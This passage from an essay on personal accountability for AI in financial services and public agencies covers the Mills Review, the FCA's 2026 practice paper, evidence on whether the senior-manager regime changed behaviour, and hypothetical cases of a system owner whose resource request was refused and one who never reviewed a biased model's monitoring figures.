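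According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, no firm that spoke to the Review wanted to change the accountability model, but firms wanted clearer guidance. The Review argued that in a race to adopt AI, personal accountability could discourage firms from putting growth above everything else and treating sanctions as "a priced risk rather than a constraint". It recommended that the FCA clarify how senior managers can show that they took reasonable steps.

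Firms also have a commercial reason to settle who answers for what. According to Freshfields, the Review expects that a firm that can't allocate responsibility for losses caused by another company's agent will probably ask a person to confirm every step. That would remove much of the convenience of using an agent.

On 19 October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision, its talks with industry and its AI testing programmes. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) lists the collection's three main subjects as the treatment of consumers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Wraight's *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026) reports that the FCA found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. So the regime that makes senior managers personally accountable,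 now ten years old, has not ensured that firms know who answers for their AI.

David Rundle of the law firm BCLP said in November that the paper "shines little light on regulatory expectations", according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). The criticism is plausible, because an example can help a manager recognise a bad arrangement without showing how much testing a particular tool needs. A fixed list of steps would give managers more certainty, but firms could complete it and still miss an obvious fault.

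Enforcement may eventually clarify the standard. In Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, lawyers warn that the FCA is ready to use supervision and enforcement against failings it found at more than 200 firms. Addleshaw Goddard says most existing enforcement decisions predate the spread of AI, so for now managers have to reason from cases like TSB's.

### Whether the regime changed behaviour

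The PRA evaluated the regime in 2020, using a survey and interviews. Around 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the firms were answering their own regulator and may have described what managers wrote down more than what they did. The survey also had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the regime's effect from everything else that changed after the financial crisis.

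The regime's staggered start allows a better test. Between March 2016 and December 2018 it covered banks but not most insurers, so researchers could compare how complaints, rule breaches or losses changed in the two industries. They would have to allow for other differences between banking and insurance, and for the fact that managers who fear sanctions may report more problems, which would make a successful regime look like a failure at first.

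The firms' support for the accountability model in the Mills Review is also hard to interpret. They may think the model improves decisions, find it tolerable because regulators seldom punish anyone, or prefer rules they know to new ones written for AI.

### An owner who asked and was refused

Suppose cuts at the benefits agency again leave caseworkers only 7.5 minutes for each flag, so 300 households a month wrongly go without money instead of 100. The owner sends the finance director these figures and asks for 167 more hours of review a month. The director refuses, and six months later a newspaper reports on the stopped payments.

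The director has to answer for the refusal and for the 1,200 extra households harmed over the six months. But the refusal does not automatically clear the owner. Letting flags lapse when nobody had time to check them properly would have reduced the harm to 38 households a month, at a cost of about €131,000 in improper claims. If the owner had the authority to accept that loss but left the hurried checks in place, the owner must explain why 262 more households lost their money each month.

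If the director refused this option too, the owner should have gone to the board or the internal auditors. An owner who has done that and still cannot get the time or authority has taken reasonable steps. The agency should also let such an owner resign from the role in writing, so that the register shows the system has no owner.

Some requests serve mainly to protect the owner. An owner who asks for ten new caseworkers, expecting a refusal, and files the email as proof of having asked has done little for claimants. A serious request gives the number of people at risk, the cost of helping them and a cheaper alternative, so the director has to make a real choice.

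### An owner who never looked

Another owner has enough staff and full authority to suspend the model, but never opens the monthly figures. Over a year, the model wrongly flags people in shared housing 2,400 times. When an investigator asks about the errors, the owner truthfully says that nobody reported a problem.

Not knowing about the problem doesn't excuse the owner, whose duty was to find out. The model wrongly flagged valid claims from shared housing about six times as often as other valid claims, so an analyst could have found the gap in an afternoon. The owner answers for the missing check and for letting the harm continue after the month when a reasonable check would have revealed it. The developer still answers for the biased training data.

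The judgement changes if checking the system would not have helped. Suppose the model's mistakes affected a group that makes only ten claims a month, and even a careful owner would have needed more than a year of data to notice them. The owner still neglected the job, and the agency would be right to appoint someone else, but it would be wrong to blame the owner for harm that a diligent person could not have prevented.

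Other people may share the blame for the neglect. The owner's manager received no monitoring report for a year and apparently never asked for one. If the register named the owner after a predecessor left and nobody told the new owner, the agency is mostly at fault. It can guard against both failures by requiring each new owner to sign to accept the role and by automatically alerting the manager when a monthly report is missing.
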